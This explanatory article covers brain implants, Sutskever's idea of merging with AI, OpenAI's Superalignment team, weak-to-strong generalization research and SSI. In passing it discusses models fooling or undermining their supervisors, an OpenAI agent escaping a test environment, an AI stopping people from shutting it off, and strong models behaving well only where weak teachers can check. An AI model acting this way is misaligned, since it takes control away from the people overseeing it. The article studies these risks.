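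By November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in studies of Neuralink's brain implant, which remains experimental. That month, US regulators allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that manufacturers use to seek permission to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company didn't disclose the trial's size or length.

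The devices have improved quickly. Łysoń (2026) reports in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that Neuralink collected over 50,000 hours (5.7 years) of brain activity from its participants. Training an AI on these recordings made calibration several times faster, according to Jin (2026) in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* that one participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits a second.

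Researchers usually calculate this rate by subtracting wrong selections per second from correct ones and multiplying the result by log₂(N − 1), where N is the number of targets on the screen. With 900 targets, each selection counts for about 9.8 bits, so 11.32 bits a second would mean about 69 correct clicks a minute. That is excellent for someone who can't move their hands, but it is also almost exactly the speed of the phone typing that Musk wanted to improve on.

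Speech implants reach similar rates. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS had produced 75 words a minute within a week of starting to use its device, with about one word in 17 wrong. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 75 words a minute is seven or eight bits a second. The headline of 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) describes this as close to normal conversation, though most English speakers talk about twice as fast. The figures come from one person, and Neuralink didn't disclose what the test involved.

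*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) gives better evidence that such a device can last. It describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant independently every day for two years and worked full time.

All these devices carry information out of the brain, whereas Sutskever's proposal depends on carrying understanding into it. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would send signals inward, and Musk says it will let even people born blind see, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. But producing an image is far simpler than producing an understanding of, say, a trade negotiation. Nobody knows how to write that kind of understanding into the brain, which probably stores it in the strengths of enormous numbers of connections, in a pattern that differs from person to person.

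Another obstacle is that electrodes reach so little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) puts the share that 1,000 electrodes can capture at 0.001% at most. Aleph is developing a rival technology and has an interest in making electrodes look poor, but the figure is generous. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so if each electrode followed one, the device would reach one neuron in 86 million. Aleph instead sends ultrasound through the skull to map blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. So far it has produced a detailed picture of blood vessels.

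Altman has put money and time into the same approach. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported in January 2026 that he co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. The article's writer had introduced Altman to one of the scientific founders. The company wants to put proteins into neurons to make their activity visible to ultrasound. Electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres. It can pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across, though a cube of that size still holds dozens of neurons.

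Delivering the proteins would probably require a gene therapy, and no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, another co-founder, said the work would "probably take many years". After consulting scientists across the field, he and Altman had concluded that no existing approach would lead to the kind of device they wanted. That is a striking admission from people raising money for brain-computer interfaces, although it also helps explain why they wanted a new company. Sutskever's Neuralink++ is even further away, because it needs a way to transfer understanding as well as a better connection.

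The transcriber of the Strohband interview suggests starting with something easier, and would like people to pay more attention to augmented reality and to brain-computer interfaces that need no surgery. He thinks these could achieve a lot and improve sooner.

### Would merging keep people involved?

Even if the engineering worked, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt that a faster connection would help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that people act and think at about 10 bits a second, whether typing, talking or solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in around a billion. They predict that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's latest results fit that prediction well. If the prediction holds, almost all of a merged person's thinking would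 happen in the machine.

Sutskever's proposal needs understanding to enter the brain without going through the slow process by which people normally learn, and he gave no reason to think it can. One reply is that a decision can matter a great deal without containing much information, since choosing whether to sign a treaty takes only one bit. But the person in his example already makes that kind of choice by reading a report and telling the AI to continue, and Sutskever thought this wasn't enough.

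Even with full understanding, the person might not have much to do. Chess players have tried a modest version of merging. In a 2005 online tournament, two amateurs working with computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding when to trust which program. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves, even if the partner is a grandmaster who understands why those moves are best.

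The philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether a person would survive merging with AI. People who hope to merge often think of a person as a pattern of information that could continue in another material. In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider points out that radical enhancement changes the pattern, so this theory gives them no assurance that the enhanced being would be them. They would need to say which changes a person can survive, and they haven't. She also warns that if computer chips can't support consciousness, replacing the wrong part of the brain could end it.

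One reply draws on Derek Parfit, who argued that strict identity matters less than the continuity of memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees. People change enormously between the ages of 10 and 60 and don't usually regard this as death. On his view, a slow merger that preserved someone's memories and concerns could be acceptable even if the result was a very different being. Schneider's worry about consciousness is also weaker for a device that adds a connection and leaves the brain in place, as Sutskever's seems to do.

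Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* is more political. It argues that turning people into digital minds would mean human extinction, and that the billionaires who control the technology would restrict access to it. The extinction charge fits Altman, who told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would "love" to have his brain uploaded, much better than Sutskever, who has talked only about people becoming part AI. The charge about access is harder to dismiss, because Core Memory estimates that the gene therapy Merge Labs would need could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per adult, or far more.

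Sutskever told Heaven that people would "choose" to merge, but his own argument implies that the choice would be less free than that. If merged people do better in business and politics, everyone else will have to join them or lose influence. *The Merge We're Not Ready For*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes Altman's version as a "one-way ratchet" that includes all people and machines. People also had little real choice about learning to read, though, and few regret it. The best answer to this concern is that refusing to merge may leave people worse off. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine how people will "maintain our collective grasp on the world" without an accelerated fusion of man and machine.

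But competition wouldn't stop once people had merged. If the human part slowed the machine part down even slightly, selection would favour beings with less of it. For example, if a merged person's wealth grew by 5% a year and a pure AI's by 10%, and both started with the same amount, the AI would have about 105 times as much after a century. Merging solves the problem of natural selection only if the human part doesn't slow the machine part down or if something limits the competition. Sutskever suggested a limit in the 2025 interview, saying it would be "materially helpful" to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how. With a low enough cap, people might be able to follow what their AIs were doing without merging with them.

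## What became of the Superalignment team after the board crisis?

The Superalignment team lasted six months after the board crisis, but Sutskever never returned to it. When OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date and set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. Most of OpenAI's existing alignment researchers joined. Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023).

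### A plan to have AI align AI

Leike's case for the team started from a weakness in how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Mathematicians have proof checkers, but no comparable tool can check whether a program does what its user wants.

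OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power to align later systems. AI systems would help people judge the work of other AI systems, while the team studied how models extend human judgements to tasks that no human can judge. The team would also automate the search for harmful behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

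In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, because he didn't see how it made the hard parts easier. One difficulty is that people must trust the automated researcher before relying on its alignment work. Leike answered that people only need to align the next generation of models, which can then help with the one after that, rather than align a superintelligence directly.

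The disagreement is about whether models will learn to fool their checkers before the checkers can detect it. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that models might one day detect and undermine their supervision. Epoch AI found that recent models prefer their own output, which is also a bad trait in an automated researcher meant to find flaws in AI.

Abeba Birhane, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who study the harm that existing AI systems do, mocked the project. In a statement that March, Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors had argued that fear of imagined future minds distracts from exploited workers and from the power AI gives a few companies. When OpenAI announced the team, it said the team would add to its work on bias and misuse, not replace it. The problem of controlling advanced AI is harder to dismiss now that an OpenAI agent has escaped from a closed test environment, but the critics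 had good reason to doubt the company's promises.

Sutskever's standard for success differed from his team's. The question in the team's announcement was how to make AI "follow human intent", whereas the "gold standard" he described to Heaven was parental care. Good parents often overrule a toddler's intent. An AI with the same attitude might stop people from switching it off, much as a parent stops a child from touching a hot stove. Parents also expect to hand over control as their children grow up, but people would always be weaker than the AI.

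Sutskever cites parents' care for babies as proof that such care is possible, but this argument also has a gap. Evolution favoured parents who looked after their children because the others left fewer descendants. Training a model to give answers that people like is a different kind of pressure and may not produce the same devotion.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In December 2023, a month after the crisis, the team published its best-known result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which Sutskever and Leike co-authored. Nobody could test how people would supervise a superintelligence, so the team had a weak AI model supervise a strong one.

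They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained the larger model on correct answers instead, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They measured success as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

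Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the large model gets 90% when it learns from correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, so its PGR is 50%. If it copied all of the teacher's answers, including the errors, it would score 60% and have a PGR of zero.

A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task. For example, if a beginner in French marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and gets some wrong, a fluent speaker who sees the marks can still work out what the beginner was trying to do and do it better.

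Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Their results varied a great deal by task:

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About 50% for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% |
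| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the lesson up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations: 10 to 20 percentage points more |

The last task had the worst results, and it is the closest to real alignment work because companies use such predictions to train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Kahn (2024) later wrote in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that a weaker model had successfully controlled a stronger one, which overstates the results. The weak model only supplied labels, and the experiments tested whether the strong model would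 answer questions correctly.

The confidence method encourages the student, the larger model, to keep its own answer when it disagrees with the teacher. This helps when the student is right, as it usually is about grammar. But a disagreement about what an AI should be allowed to do might be the first sign that the AI's values are wrong, and the method would train it to ignore the correction.

The paper acknowledges two other ways in which its setup may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like the ones in the test, whereas no one can write examples of superhuman work to train a superhuman model on. The researchers began to address the second problem by using AlexNet, Sutskever's network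 from 2012, to teach a newer vision model that had never been trained on labelled images. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

Later theory explains part of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated (for example, right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident), and training has to stop before the student learns the teacher's mistakes.

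The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. In the simplest version, which uses squared error, if the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The reasoning resembles Pythagoras's theorem. The student picks the closest match to the teacher's labels from all the answers it can represent. If the truth is also among those answers, moving away from the teacher's labels brings the student closer to the truth.

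The proof assumes that the student is only trying to fit the labels. A model with goals of its own could disagree with them for other reasons. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024), Wenkai Yang and colleagues found that strong students could behave well in areas their weak teachers knew about and badly in areas they didn't, which is the failure the Superalignment team most needed to rule out.

### The firing and the testimony

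Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board did it. He confirmed this under oath on 11 May 2026, in the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). So he was already considering it when he spoke to Heaven, and had been since about the time ChatGPT came out.

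At the board's request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Reuters, he testified that he had thought about Altman's removal for a year and discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. This is a weaker claim than the Reuters headline, which says he spent the year collecting the evidence. In an earlier deposition, he said that most of the screenshots in the document came from Murati and that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people involved.

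On 17 November 2023 the board voted to dismiss Altman and had Sutskever give him the news. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever says the idea did not excite him. On 20 November he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return.

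Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He also stood by his authorship of the memo, so he seems to have regretted the consequences of the firing more than his reasons for it.

Many early reports described a dispute over safety and speed. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) still gave that account, with Sutskever trying to slow development and Altman pushing for profit. The court testimony, however, is mostly about honesty and management. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove Altman, testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving his honesty and resistance to oversight.

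The two explanations overlap, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive says can't supervise safety. Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals. But nothing in the reported testimony supports the theory that he had seen something frightening in the laboratory and acted to stop it.

Sutskever now runs a competitor, which is a reason for caution about his account. But he valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so damaging the company could cost him a lot of money. He also criticised Musk, saying that Musk's early push for control "felt aggressive". Altman testified the next day and denied being dishonest. Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts, and both were still running OpenAI at the end of November 2026.

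### The missing computing power

Sutskever lost his board seat when Altman returned. According to some reports, he led the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after November. He announced his departure from OpenAI on 14 May 2024. Leike resigned within days, and the company disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups.

Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI budgeted a much smaller share each quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions.

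The promise was vague. One source said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large allocation at the end. It was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total tripled every year, it would be 81 times as large by July 2027, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.25% of that total.

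Five of the sources said the team's shortage of resources worsened after the board crisis, and another said it had existed from the start, which can both be true. Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about resources. By helping to remove Altman, he probably weakened the work he cared about most.

The sources were anonymous, partly because under OpenAI's exit agreements former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the computing power. Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing" of models under development.

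The Superalignment team's task was to prepare for failures that people couldn't recognise. More testing of current models doesn't replace that work, though it is a sensible way to find recognisable failures.

An earlier dispute gives some support to those who doubt OpenAI's promises. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever and Amodei each now run a competitor to OpenAI. Amodei had wanted to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter under which it might merge with and assist another AI project. According to a passage from the investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, he discovered that a deal with Microsoft let it block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it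 aloud and then had a colleague confirm it to him. Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange.

Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working on weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. OpenAI's original four-year deadline for solving superintelligence alignment is July 2027. OpenAI said it would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced the machine-learning and safety communities. Given what Pachocki wrote about the state of alignment in September 2026, OpenAI will almost certainly miss the deadline.

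### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024 Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said the company would release nothing until then. Without customers or product deadlines, SSI would avoid the pressures Leike had complained about. Gross, its first chief executive, left for Meta a year later, and Sutskever took over.

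By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about developing superintelligence out of public view. He told Dwarkesh Patel that going straight to superintelligence was still the default plan, but that he now saw more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine such systems until they see them. He added that aircraft became safer because engineers studied crashes and corrected the faults. That comparison doesn't cover the human extinction that the Superalignment announcement had warned of, because nobody would be left to study what went wrong.

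He had also replaced the parental standard with the goal of an AI that cares about sentient life in general. He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he suggested that this explains why they feel for animals. An AI might come to care about other minds in the same way. But understanding does not guarantee kindness, since con artists often understand their victims well and many people who love animals still eat them.

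Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. With a quadrillion AIs and ten billion people, only one sentient being in 100,000 would be human, and an AI that cared equally about all of them would have little reason to put people first. Sutskever accepted the point and said his criterion might not be the best, though he wanted companies to consider it. His earlier comparison with parents avoided this problem because parents favour their own children, and he lost that reassurance by making the AI's concern impartial.

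His wish to cap the power of the strongest systems was partly a response to this worry. A year later Altman and Brockman proposed their own shared limits, and Constantin reports that they want the first to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The difficulty of monitoring models also led Leike to propose the Superalignment team, and in 2023 OpenAI hoped to solve the problem within four years. OpenAI now wants every lab to stop at that limit until someone solves it.

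A limit based on perplexity scores, the measure OpenAI favours, would not cap power in Sutskever's sense, though. A company could gain power without changing a model's perplexity by running a million copies or giving each one longer to work.

In July 2026, Nvidia promised SSI more computing power from its new Vera Rubin systems (NVIDIA, 2026). *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested after a rare look at SSI's secret research, which Nvidia said had reached significant milestones. Nvidia is not a neutral judge. Globes puts its investment at about $5 billion and expects much of that money to return to Nvidia through chip sales. The Superalignment team had planned to share its results widely, but SSI had released no notable models or papers by July 2026, so outsiders cannot assess whether its work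 is safe.

On 26 August, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected the company to launch its first language model within days. More than three months later, it apparently hasn't. Globes also reported that SSI seems to have built a model that updates its own connections as it processes text, which would be a form of the continual learning Sutskever described to Patel. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from unnamed experts and a researcher's post about a model from a company he didn't identify.

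Globes adds that such a model should be safer. It could also be harder to make safe, because a model that keeps learning after release may come to differ from the version its makers tested.
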